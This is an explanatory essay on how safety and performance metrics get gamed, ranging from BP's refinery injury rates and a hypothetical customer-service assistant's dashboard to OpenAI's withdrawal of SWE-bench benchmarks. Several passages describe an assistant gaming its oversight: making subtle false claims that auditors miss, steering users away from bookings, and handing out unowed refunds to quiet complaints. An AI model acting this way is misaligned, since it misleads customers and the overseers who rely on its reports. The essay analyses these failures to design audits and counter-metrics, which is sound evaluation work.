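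Injury rates mostly measure personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes that usually hurt one worker at a time. Explosions fall under process safety, which concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed equipment. Explosions are so rare that they hardly affect injury rates in an ordinary year. If a refinery's yearly chance of an explosion rose from 1% to 5%, the increase would not affect its injury rate in 95 years out of 100. BP could make its workers safer from falls while its equipment became more dangerous.

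BP executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on the accident. The government's workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake. Its focus on sites with high injury rates had drawn attention away from rarer catastrophes, according to a board finding quoted by CBS News.

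The refinery also had records of material escaping from its equipment, with 399 incidents in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. Better reporting could explain some of the rise, but it at least warranted an investigation. The site's own business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". It also said that people left some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences.

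A new metric based on BP's incident databases would still have missed some of the warnings. The system that released the fuel in 2005 had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three were in no BP database. BP had recorded the other five as environmental releases, and it had investigated only two as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower that overflowed had risen above the range of its measuring instrument in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Operators had not reported this, and managers had not reviewed the computer records that showed it.

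Criticism of BP's reliance on injury rates is not just hindsight, because the British regulator had already told the company that they were not a reliable guide to the risk of a major accident. It did so in its report on three serious incidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland.

### A search procedure

The customer-service company's testers can look for similar gaps before an accident. For each metric, they write down how it could improve while somebody becomes worse off. They then name someone who would notice the harm and collect evidence from a source that the dashboard does not use.

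| Metric | How it could improve while somebody is worse off | Who would notice | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved without a human | Customers give up and pay for bookings they tried to cancel | Their banks | Disputed card payments |
| Response time | The assistant answers before it checks the order | Employees who correct the mistakes | Interviews with telephone staff |
| User ratings | The assistant makes pleasant promises that the company won't keep | Customers, some weeks later | Calls to a random sample of customers after 60 days |
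| Serious incidents | Harm moves to places where nobody reports it | Hotels that turn guests away | The hotels' own records |

The second column should describe a person and a loss, such as a customer who pays for two hotel rooms. "Lower quality" is too vague to search for. The testers should give priority to a harm if they can't think of anyone who would notice it, because complaints are unlikely to reveal it.

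Testers also have to check that any source they use to find uncounted harm is independent of the dashboard. A survey sent only to customers whose cases were marked resolved depends on the same counting rule as the resolution rate. A complaints line that the assistant answers isn't independent either, because the assistant could close the complaints too.

### Comparing the sources

| Source | What it is good for | Main weakness |
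|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Finding unexpected harms cheaply | Many people never discover the harm or never complain |
| Interviews | Explaining how a good number can be misleading | They can't show how common a problem is |
| Long-running control groups | Measuring slow effects that the system causes | They need many people and an outcome that the company can measure for everyone |
| Expert sampling | Estimating how common a harm is | It takes a lot of work, and experts can share a blind spot |

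Complaints are best at revealing large, obvious problems. OpenAI recognised its mistake within days, partly from user feedback, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The customer-service company has about 1,900 conversations a week, and the traveller whose room the assistant cancelled will not find out until he reaches the hotel. Having few complaints is therefore weak evidence that customers are safe, but even a single complaint can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had listed.

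Interviews often reveal things that staff know but the figures don't show. BP relied heavily on computer-based safety training, and most of its refineries would have looked impressive if it had reported how many workers eventually passed. But employees told the Baker panel that people could retake the same test until they passed, and some said that supervisors had taken tests for workers. The panel did not establish how often this happened, but these accounts were reason enough not to use passes as a measure of knowledge. At the customer-service company, someone other than the staff's own managers should conduct the interviews and include former employees and former customers.

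For a control group, the company could let employees serve a random 5% of customers for a year while the assistant serves the rest. Because the customers are chosen at random, later differences between the groups are probably due to the assistant, not to the kind of customer. An ordinary A/B test also assigns customers at random, but it often ends before slow harms appear.

Choosing an outcome to compare is difficult because the control group may have too few cases of a rare one. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant does serious harm in 1% of 100,000 conversations, employees do so in 0.4%, and 8% of harmed customers dispute a payment with their bank. The control group of 5,000 conversations would have only one or two disputed payments, and only four even if employees were as harmful as the assistant. The company could easily mistake chance for a real difference or miss a real one.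 It would do better to compare something it can observe for every customer, such as whether they book again, though this measures harm less directly.

In expert sampling, experts choose cases without regard to the dashboard and examine them much more thoroughly than usual. The Baker panel's technical consultants did this at BP's refinery in Cherry Point, Washington. BP's figures showed almost no overdue equipment inspections there from 2000 to 2006, but the consultants found several vessels overdue for inspection and many overdue pipe inspections. In 2002, BP's own auditors had found 207 valves, tanks and vessels past their inspection dates, yet the refinery's figure for that year was zero. Staff may have caught up on the inspections before the end of the year, but the panel doubted that the figures reflected real conditions.

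BP paid for the panel, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted. The panel let BP check its report for factual errors but kept control of the content. The customer-service company will probably also have to pay its own investigators, so it should agree in advance that they choose the sample and that managers can correct facts but not remove findings.

### Estimating what neither list contains

Once the company has a second list of incidents, it can estimate how many are missing from both. The method is called capture–recapture, after the way biologists estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch another group. If a tenth of the second group carries marks, they infer that they marked about a tenth of the population.

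The figures in this paragraph are illustrative. In the company's first year, the dashboard lists 135 serious incidents. The testers also collect 80 complaints about serious incidents from banks and a consumer organisation, sources that do not feed the dashboard. Ten of these complaints, or 12.5%, match incidents on the dashboard. The dashboard may therefore contain about the same share of all serious incidents, which would make the total about 1,080 (135 / 0.125).

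This simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small. Chapman's version corrects for most of that error. If *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of incidents on both, the estimated total is

*N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1*

Here the estimated total is 136 × 81 / 11 − 1, or about 1,000 incidents. The two lists contain 205 different incidents between them, so about 800 are on neither. The dashboard would include about 13.5% of all incidents.

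The usual formula for the variance of this estimate is

*(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]*

Its square root, the standard error, is about 258. Roughly two standard errors in each direction gives a 95% range of 500 to 1,500. This range is rough because the estimate depends heavily on the ten matches. With 15 matches the estimate would be about 690, and with five about 1,840, so the true uncertainty extends further upwards than downwards.

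Mistakes in the lists also affect the estimate. If there were 15 matches but the testers missed five because customers had used different names, the estimate would be 1,000 instead of 690. If 20 of the unmatched complaints did not meet the company's definition of a serious incident, removing them would reduce the estimate to about 750. Both lists therefore have to use the same definition and cover the same period, and someone should check the matches by hand.

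Dependence between the lists can cause a larger error. The method assumes that an incident on the dashboard is as likely to lead to a complaint as any other incident. But the detector looks for customers who protest in the chat, and those customers may also be more willing to complain to a bank. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if employees contact the customers whose cases reach the dashboard and fix their problems, because those customers then have no reason to complain and the overlap shrinks.

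The testers can see how much this matters by trying different complaint rates for the incidents that the dashboard missed. Ten of the 135 incidents on the dashboard led to complaints, a rate of 7.4%. The other 70 complaints came from missed incidents. Dividing 70 by the assumed complaint rate estimates the number of missed incidents, and adding 135 gives the total.

| An incident on the dashboard leads to a complaint | Complaint rate for incidents the dashboard missed | Estimated total |
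|---|---|---|
| Half as often as one it missed | 14.8% | About 610 |
| Equally often | 7.4% | 1,080 |
| Twice as often | 3.7% | About 2,030 |

The last total is well outside the range of 500 to 1,500, because that range allows for chance but not for dependence. The testers could make separate estimates for customers who protested in the chat and those who didn't, but with only ten matches, each estimate would be very uncertain. A third list, for example from hotels, would help them check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others.

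Some harms cannot appear on either list. If the assistant fails to apply a discount and the customer never finds out, no detector will flag the chat and no bank will receive a complaint. Capture–recapture leaves such cases out of the total, however carefully the testers match the lists.

Expert sampling can find these incidents. Suppose experienced staff choose 1,000 of the year's 100,000 conversations at random, check each against the booking and payment records, and call the customer after 60 days. If they find ten serious incidents, they can estimate a total of 1,000 for the year, with a range from about 500 to 1,800. This estimate is about as precise as the one from the two lists and does not depend on who complains, but it requires customers to answer the telephone and staff to recognise every harm in the sample.

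The second list is useful even if the company trusts none of these estimates. The 205 known incidents amount to almost four a week, compared with 2.6 on the dashboard alone. Counting all of them lowers the chance that every week in a four-week run meets the target of two from about 7% to about 0.4%, if incidents arrive independently and at random and the company waits for the complaints to come in.

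## Changing the metric and testing it again

The customer-service company's testers have found several ways in which the dashboard is misleading. Each needs its own repair, and every repair has a drawback. An audit can help when a vendor misfiles incidents, but a wrong counting rule has to be corrected separately.

| What the testers found | Repair | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who give up count as resolved | A counter-metric, such as the share of "resolved" customers who contact the company again or dispute a payment within 60 days | The company waits two months for each result |
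| A good average hides bad results for some customers | A minimum level for each group | Small groups produce noisy figures and false alarms |
| Whoever classifies incidents can lower the count | Random audits by people with no stake in the result | Staff time |
| The vendor tunes the assistant to known test cases | Unpublished cases that change regularly | The vendor can't check its result, and old and new scores are hard to compare |
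| The vendor works on the resolution rate and little else | A smaller bonus | The vendor may make less effort overall |
| The vendor's ranker has learned the mistakes in the score | A staff assessment that nobody uses for training or selection | Engineers lose their best feedback |

### Counter-metrics and minimum levels

The company can use its records of the outage to check whether a counter-metric would get worse under gaming. During the outage, 300 customers got no help, but their cases would still have counted as resolved. If the proposed counter-metric works, those 300 should have called again or disputed payments far more often than customers whose problems the assistant had solved. User ratings would probably fail this check, because people who give up rarely answer surveys.

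Adding metrics doesn't help if the same trick raises all of them. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests more subjects to get a fuller picture of learning, which achieves nothing if students cheat on every test. But he argues that even a rough measure of a neglected outcome can help. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art counts for nothing. Adding a crude count of hours spent on art at least discourages the school from dropping it.

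The vendor may know of better measures than the company does, but it has reason to mention only some of them. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that an evaluated party prefers to reveal measures that separate the hardest tasks from the rest, and to conceal those that separate the easiest. The vendor would then be willing to help the company identify difficult complaints, but not the delivery questions that any software could answer.

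The company should not average the counter-metric with the resolution rate, because the vendor could then offset a bad result on one with a good result on the other. Setting a minimum for the counter-metric prevents this, but the measured figure can easily fall below the minimum by chance. Suppose the assistant's true resolution rate for second-language customers is 65%, the minimum is 60%, and the company checks 100 of their cases each week. The figure has about a 12% chance of falling below the minimum in any given week, and about a 41% chance of doing so at least once in four weeks. Pooling the 400 cases from those four weeks reduces the risk of a false alarm to about 2%, but makes a single bad week harder to see.

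### Manheim's design process

Manheim sets out six steps for designing a metric. The designer first works out how the system produces its results and whom the metric will affect, then identifies the goals, and then decides which qualities matter most, such as low cost, quick feedback, simplicity, fairness, trust and resistance to corruption. The fourth step is to list possible measures and what each leaves out, so a company that begins with whatever its software already logs has skipped the first three. The fifth is to plan how people will use the numbers and to hold a pre-mortem, in which participants imagine that the metric has failed and explain why. The sixth is to set a date for reviewing the metric and to name events that would trigger an earlier review.

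He also describes remedies for gaming and the conditions under which they fail.

| Remedy | How it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several different measures | Each covers something the others miss | The same trick raises all of them, or people no longer know what to aim for |
| One score that combines them | No single measure dominates | The parts conflict, or their complexity hides new ways to game the score |
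| Secret measures | People can't aim at a measure they don't know | People don't understand the goal, or they work out the measure from repeated rewards |
| Choosing the measure afterwards | Nobody can prepare for it | The people who choose it favour a result |
| Random weights | Gaming any one measure pays less | People think the rewards unfair, or stop trying |
| Human judgement | People notice sloppy work that a count would reward | Staff flatter the judges or undermine one another |
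| A standard to meet, with no reward for exceeding it | There is less pressure to push the number to extremes | People stop improving once they reach the standard, or treat a limit as a target |
| No metric | Nobody has a number to game | Nobody manages the problem at all |

A limit can become a target. After regulators capped crews' working hours and required airlines to log them, airlines tried to schedule crews close to the cap, and some crews may now work longer than before.

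If the company chose its measures after the four weeks, the managers who promised the board an assistant that issues refunds could pick the ones that made it look best. The company could avoid this by combining two remedies that work better together, publishing a list of ten measures in advance and drawing three by lot at the end.

Manheim warns against closing every loophole with another instruction. A school that counts teachers' hours in the classroom may discourage them from planning lessons, but if it also prescribes planning hours, teachers can no longer decide what their students need. He supports his advice with examples and reasoning rather than experiments that compare the remedies, so a company still has to test the remedy it chooses.

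### Audits and penalties

Random audits can deter gaming as well as reveal it. Suppose the vendor earns $50,000 if the assistant gets the power to issue refunds. In the last of the four weeks a third serious incident occurs, one more than the target allows, and the vendor can file it as a misunderstanding. All figures in this example are illustrative. Let *q* be the chance that an audit catches the vendor, *G* the gain and *F* the penalty. If a vendor that gets caught also loses the gain, misfiling the incident pays when

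*(1 − q)G > qF*

To deter the vendor, the penalty must therefore exceed *G(1 − q)/q*. The chance *q* is the share of cases the company audits multiplied by the audit's recall.

| Audit | Chance of catching the vendor | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all cases, with 60% recall | 6% | About $783,000 |
| 40% of all cases, with 90% recall | 36% | About $89,000 |
| Every case that the review process dismissed, with 60% recall | 60% | About $33,000 |

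A small vendor could not pay $783,000, so the threat would do little to deter it. But auditing 40% of cases would take 190 hours of work a week, assuming about 1,900 conversations a week and 15 minutes per audit, compared with about 48 hours for a 10% audit. The option in the last row takes much less work because the detector flagged only 270 cases in the first year and half of them counted as serious, which leaves fewer than three dismissals a week to reread. The company would still need to audit some other chats at random, since a vendor could otherwise move its gaming to cases that the detector never flags.

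The result also depends on how the vendor games the metric. If it has to misfile ten incidents to meet the target, the 10% audit has a 46% chance of catching at least one, assuming the audits catch cases independently, and a penalty of about $58,000 is enough. If it misfiles a single subtle incident and the audit's recall for such cases is only 40%, the penalty has to exceed $1.2 million.

Audits can also wrongly flag honest vendors. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, derive a more general rule for organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. The penalty has to exceed the extra gain from gaming divided by the amount gaming raises the chance of a penalty. If the 10% audit wrongly flags honest vendors 2% of the time, gaming raises that chance by only four percentage points, and the penalty has to rise to about $1,175,000.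 If the audit flags honest and dishonest vendors equally often, no penalty will deter gaming.

Very high penalties can also discourage useful behaviour, such as sharing data. If gaming brings large gains, and cooperation brings small gains but sometimes triggers an audit, raising the penalty will stop the cooperation before it stops the gaming. Kim and colleagues claim that the penalty needed to stop harmful gaming is never higher than the one at which all useful cooperation stops, but their proof does not establish this.

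### Penalties for a model

A fine can change what the vendor's engineers do, but the assistant has no money to lose. Catching the assistant in a false claim affects its later behaviour only if developers respond by lowering its reward in training, choosing another version, or changing how it is used, for instance by removing a permission.

Penalising false claims in training can also push an assistant towards subtler ones. Suppose the assistant earns one point when it falsely tells a customer that the problem is solved, nothing when it passes the case to an employee, and minus one when the auditor catches a false claim. The auditor checks every chat and catches all crude false claims but only 40% of subtle ones. A crude false claim then earns minus one, while a subtle one earns 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 points on average. Training would favour subtle false claims over honest transfers unless the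 penalty exceeded 1.5 points. Williams, Carroll and colleagues saw something similar in their booking experiment. After they filtered out harmful conversations, the assistant steered users away from booking.

For this reason, the company should keep some measures out of training. It also has to keep them out of selection, because a vendor that submits enough versions will eventually get a bad one through by luck. The company could use one sample of audited cases for penalties and training, keep another for a final check, and record how many versions have gone through that check.

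### The dispute over secrecy

Unpublished test cases protect against vendors tuning their assistants to the test. Manheim thinks secrecy works best if people meet each measure only once, which is why teachers write new exams every year. AI tests are harder to keep secret, because an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service has to send the developer the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) argues that contracts and promises not to keep logs may not stop those questions from leaking into later training. It proposes an environment that uses cryptography and secure hardware to keep each side's material secret from the other.

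Secrecy may also have side effects even when nothing leaks. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of AI companies, customers, funders and a regulator. Making benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on a few. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, not a prediction.

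Kim and colleagues simulated a shared training project in which 30% of participants gamed the metric. When they cut the weight of public tests from 100% to 20%, the gap between the metric and true welfare shrank from about 0.06 to 0.01, but welfare fell from about 0.34 to 0.31 and participation fell from 67% to 60%. A smaller gap is therefore not always a better outcome. They also prove that private tests reduce gaming, but they assume that nobody can game the private tests, and whether anyone can is much of what a company would want to know.

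Critics of secrecy worry more about who holds power. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), whoever runs a private benchmark has sole control over access, updates and scoring, and AI evaluations lack the proctors and appeals that important human exams have. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that outsiders have more trouble telling why a score changed, and that developers can still try many versions in private and disclose only the good results. If the company withdrew the vendor's bonus because of a secret test, the vendor could not show that the test was wrong.

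Organisations have long cited gaming, by insiders as well as outsiders, as a reason for secrecy. In *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017), a head of tax analytics worried that if the office's own auditors knew how a model weighted its inputs, they would follow their idea of the model instead of its results.

Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that decision-makers also use such fears to avoid scrutiny. They say that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold. The measure must be loose enough to game, the disclosed details must concern something people can change, the change must be worth making, and it must raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The company could safely tell the vendor that it draws audits at random from all chats,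 because the vendor can't influence the draw. Disclosing the list of words that the company's detector looks for would meet all four conditions.

Cofone and Strandburg would always publish an error profile, which shows how often a measure is wrong in each direction and for each group. More sensitive details could go to independent auditors or a government agency. They accept that keeping a gameable measure secret is sometimes the best option available, when a better measure would be too difficult or expensive to build. But they are suspicious of decision-makers who tolerate many false positives and then refuse disclosure because gaming might add more. The customer-service company would be doing this if it kept its resolution rule secret to prevent gaming, since the rule already counts many unsolved cases as resolved.

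Their argument is persuasive for counting rules and error rates, but weaker for individual test cases, which a vendor can easily train on. The company could publish the rules and error rates at once, and release each set of cases after retiring it so that the vendor can challenge past results. Until then, it can follow the practice *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) proposes for its private test set, in which each evaluation uses fixed, recorded versions of the data, prompts, code and AI judge. The scoring scripts are public, but outsiders see only overall results from the private cases. An auditor with access to the cases could then repeat the evaluation.

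### Better tests or continuing inquiry

In their essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that better tests alone will never be enough, because AI systems and their developers adapt to every new test and overseers who only replace tests that no longer work are always late. They want overseers to treat a failed metric as evidence about their own assumptions, which they call double-loop learning, following the management theorist Chris Argyris. If the customer-service company only replaced the rule that counts silent customers as resolved, that would be single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would also require it to ask why it took silence for satisfaction and whether its other targets rest on the same mistake.

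They propose regular independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses that make a benchmark invalid unless someone revalidates it. Reviewers would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores or rising scores without better results in real use. They would also ask who is being harmed, what would count as evidence of failure, and who has the right to raise the question.

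The essay's main example is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. The instruments used to approve the mirror were badly calibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent check. This is a good argument for testing the tests, but the mirror did not adapt to its inspection. An independent measurement before launch could have caught the error, so the example also supports people who only want better tests. The claim that all metrics decay under enough pressure goes beyond the evidence, since some of the benchmarks that Berkeley researchers repaired withstood repeated attacks, though only from one attacker.

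There is also a strong case for measurable rules. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that regulators want clear thresholds and that buyers want to compare products. A vendor can prepare for a published rule and show that it complied, which is much harder when the questions keep changing. A rule set in advance also restrains the people who apply it. Manheim warns that managers who can apply metrics selectively may use them to disguise decisions made on other grounds. An open-ended inquiry gives them even more room to do so. England's hospital targets led to serious gaming, but waiting times also seem to have improved, and an ongoing discussion about what waiting means would probably not have improved them as much.

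Inquiry is the better way to find out whether a metric still measures what it used to, but it does not by itself make anyone act. This limit is implicit in the proposal for sunset clauses, which are fixed rules with a date. The company could adopt one by letting each target expire after a year unless someone outside the project has compared it with the judgement of experienced staff.

### The repaired dashboard

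After these changes, the company's dashboard might look like this. All figures are illustrative.

| Displayed number | New counting rule | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | Staff check a random sample of cases against booking and payment records, and call the customers after 60 days | At least 65% |
| Worst-served group | The same check on at least 100 cases each for simple questions, complaints and second-language customers | At least 50% in every group |
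| Repeated trouble | Share of "resolved" customers who contact the company again about the same problem or dispute a payment within 60 days | No more than 10% |
| Response time | Median wait for a reply that addresses the question | Under 60 seconds, with no bonus for going faster |
| Serious incidents | Incidents from the company's own records and from banks, counted once each, with estimated recall beside the total | No more than 2 a week |
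| User ratings | As before | None |

The vendor does not see the staff's assessments until after the decision about refunds, so it can't train the assistant on them. The testers then repeat their attacks, plant new failures and rerun cases that the assistant handled well. An assistant that sends blank replies would now fail, because staff would see that it hadn't solved any problems.

The new dashboard has a weakness that four weeks of testing would not reveal, because it appears only once the assistant can pay people. A customer who receives $20 is less likely to call again or dispute a payment, and more likely to tell the staff that everything is fine. The assistant could therefore improve two of its numbers by giving money to unhappy customers, whether or not the company owes them anything. Doing this 5,000 times a year would cost the company $100,000. This could happen without anyone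 intending it, since an assistant that the vendor trains to avoid repeated contacts could learn it from customers who stopped writing after a refund.

The company could add another counter-metric by having employees check a random sample of refunds and count the ones the company did not owe. But the assistant could lower that count by refusing refunds that customers deserve, so employees would also have to check a sample of refusals. The testers can try both checks in a copy of the system before the assistant handles real money.

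## Deciding what a metric may decide

After the testers repair and retest the customer-service dashboard, the company still has to decide how much should depend on it. Under the original plan, four weeks of good results would automatically give the assistant the power to issue refunds. This kind of automatic trigger is the highest of four levels of authority a company can give a metric.

| Grade | What happens when the number changes | What the company should know first | Metrics at this grade after the repairs |
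|---|---|---|---|
| Observed only | Staff record it, but nobody uses it in a decision | How staff count it | User ratings |
| Advisory | People consider it, but must give other reasons for their decision | Which cases it misses and who can influence it | Response time |
| Able to block | A bad result stops or reverses a permission until someone reviews it | How often its alarms are false | Serious incidents, repeated trouble |
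| Able to permit | A good result grants a permission without further judgement | How often a bad assistant could get a good result | None yet |

A metric can move up a grade without anyone deciding that it should, as token counts may have done at Amazon. The company should therefore record each metric's grade and periodically ask staff whether they use the metric accordingly.

### Why permission needs more evidence

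Suppose the vendor delivers 200 versions of the assistant, and half of them would do serious damage if they could issue refunds. A metric raises an alarm for 30 of the 100 bad versions and 5 of the 100 good ones. (All figures for the company are again illustrative.) Of the 35 alarms, 86% are genuine. But the metric raises no alarm for the other 165 versions, and 70 of those, or 42%, are bad.

Whether 42% is too high depends on what is at stake. If *B* is the yearly benefit of giving refund power to a good assistant, *L* is the yearly loss from giving it to a bad one, and *p* is the chance that the assistant is bad, granting the power pays on average only if

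*p < B / (B + L)*

With a benefit of $60,000 and a loss of $240,000, the limit is 20%. The company should therefore block a version that raises an alarm, but the metric is far too weak to justify giving a version refund power just because it raised none.

Blind spots widen this difference because they make a lack of alarms less informative without making an alarm less informative. Gaming widens it too. The vendor, the supervisor and the managers all gain when a version passes, so most gaming produces false passes. This supports OpenAI's rule change after the GPT-4o update, which allows qualitative doubts to block a launch. A few testers' unease can justify a delay, even though their enthusiasm would be a poor reason to release a model.

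False alarms limit the argument for easy blocking. Suppose only 50 versions in 1,000 are bad, and the metric raises an alarm for 15 of them and for 95 of the good ones. Only 14% of its alarms are now genuine. If each alarm blocked a version for a year, the company would avoid $3.6 million in losses but give up $5.7 million in benefits. Customers would also have to wait for an employee to approve refunds that a good assistant could have issued at once. Reviewers who see six false alarms for every genuine one may stop taking alarms seriously.

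Most of this cost comes from the length of the block. If someone reviews each alarm within a week, a false alarm costs about $1,150 in lost benefits instead of $60,000. A metric that can block should therefore have a named reviewer and a review deadline.

Blocking is also not always the cautious choice. A fraud score that stops refunds lets the company keep money it may owe to customers, so the score needs as much evidence behind it as a metric that permits actions.

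### The decision record

The company should write its reasons on one page before anyone grants or refuses the refund power. The record below uses a new round of planted failures, run after the repairs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the assistant may issue refunds of up to $100 without an employee's approval |
| Authority of the dashboard | Serious incidents and repeated trouble can block; no metric can permit |
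| Visible share | About 20%, or 205 known serious incidents out of an estimated 1,000 a year; plausibly from 10% to 40% |
| Recall by class | Crude failures: 30 of 30 (95% interval 89–100%). Subtle failures: 20 of 30 (49–81%) |
| Tolerated optimisation pressure | A ranker that chooses among at most 16 replies; not tested against a year of retraining |
| Unresolved blind spots | Losses that customers never discover; refunds that keep unhappy customers quiet; people who would write only to get money |
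| Who may override | The head of finance, who has no stake in the project, can lift a block for seven days and must give written reasons |
| Expiry | Six months after signing |
| Triggers for a new test | A new or retrained model; a new tool or refund limit; a new language, country or channel; a change in the vendor's bonus or in staff targets; a score close to its maximum |
| Verdict | Refused. The assistant may propose refunds, and an employee decides on each one |

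Two of these entries seem inconsistent. If a third of real failures are crude and the rest subtle, the results for planted failures imply that the dashboard shows about 78% of real failures, but the visible share is only about 20%. Either planted failures are easier to catch than real ones, or most real harm is lost before the point where testers insert their cases. A company that looked only at recall would believe it was missing about one incident in five, when it may be missing about four in five.

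The assistant misses the company's own target, with known incidents well above two a week. Even if it met the target, a visible share of 20% would mean about ten real incidents for every two displayed. The company also collected all of this evidence while the assistant had no money to give away.

Letting the assistant propose refunds supplies some of the missing evidence at little risk. Testers can see how it handles people who want money they are not owed. They should also mix some plainly wrong proposals in with the real ones, to check that employees are not approving everything. If experienced staff compare 300 randomly chosen proposals with the payment records and find none wrong, then by the rule of three, probably fewer than about 1% of all the assistant's proposals are wrong.

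The company could then try refunds of up to $20 for 13 weeks, with a limit of $500 a week. It would lose at most $6,500 in refunds. Limiting the permission lowers *L*, so the company needs less evidence to grant it. But a spending limit doesn't protect customers whom the assistant wrongly refuses, so employees would have to check a random sample of refusals as well as refunds.

Waiting six months costs the company about $30,000 in lost benefits if the assistant is good, but saves it about $120,000 if the assistant is bad.

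Each trigger in the record changes something the testers held fixed. A new model may find a shortcut the old one missed, a new tool adds ways to fail, new customers may have problems that existing detectors don't cover, and a new bonus changes what the vendor gains. The last trigger is a score close to its maximum, because as a system improves, flawed test cases make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Two coding benchmarks lost their authority after scores neared the maximum.

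### How OpenAI withdrew two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults, each with automatic tests that a fix has to pass. Before OpenAI released it in August 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones. The benchmark already had a part in decisions when it was released. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete such tasks independently as a key component of a risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

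Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tests were responsible. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

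OpenAI also found that some models had been trained on the answers. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, so it represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 without knowing the answer, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only about three points above 80.9%.

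OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. It had checked Pro for signs that models had memorised the answers, but its February article reports no audit of Pro's tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed in July.

| | SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
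| Tasks that reviewers examined | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | Five engineers per task and, separately, AI agents supervised by a researcher |
| Tasks they judged flawed | 82 | 249 (engineers) or 200 (agents and researcher) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 34% or 27% |
| Result | OpenAI stopped reporting scores | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |

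The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, exceeding the share of tasks that were sound. Even if only 200 of the 731 tasks were broken, just 531 were sound. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task left out.

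How much a flaw in a metric matters depends on the decision the metric is used for. A test that rejects correct fixes makes a model look less capable than it is, which is a fairly mild error for someone buying a coding assistant. But if a company adds safeguards only when a model becomes dangerously capable, a low score allows the company to skip them, so understating the model's ability is more dangerous than overstating it.

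OpenAI's audits have the usual limits of self-examination. OpenAI chose what to examine, and both audits concentrated on tasks that already looked suspicious. Engineers did not review the other 362 tasks in Verified or the other 445 in Pro, so the shares in the table are probably too low. OpenAI was also unlikely to find tests in Verified that accept wrong fixes, because it chose tasks that o3 often failed. Unlike BenchJack, neither audit included attempts to fake a pass.

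OpenAI also sells coding models and could benefit from retiring a benchmark on which progress has stalled. But it reported that its own model had memorised answers, and it reversed its advice within five months. Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, also rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The findings therefore seem credible, but the company that had adopted the metric took 18 months to discover flaws that were present from the start. A replacement should therefore begin as observed only, even if the old metric had the power to permit.

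### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as information for the public, so its grade for now is observed only. That could change if companies agreed to slow AI development, because they would need some way to measure compliance. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it, based on METR's own investigation rather than the index.

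According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale designed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where no human does. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

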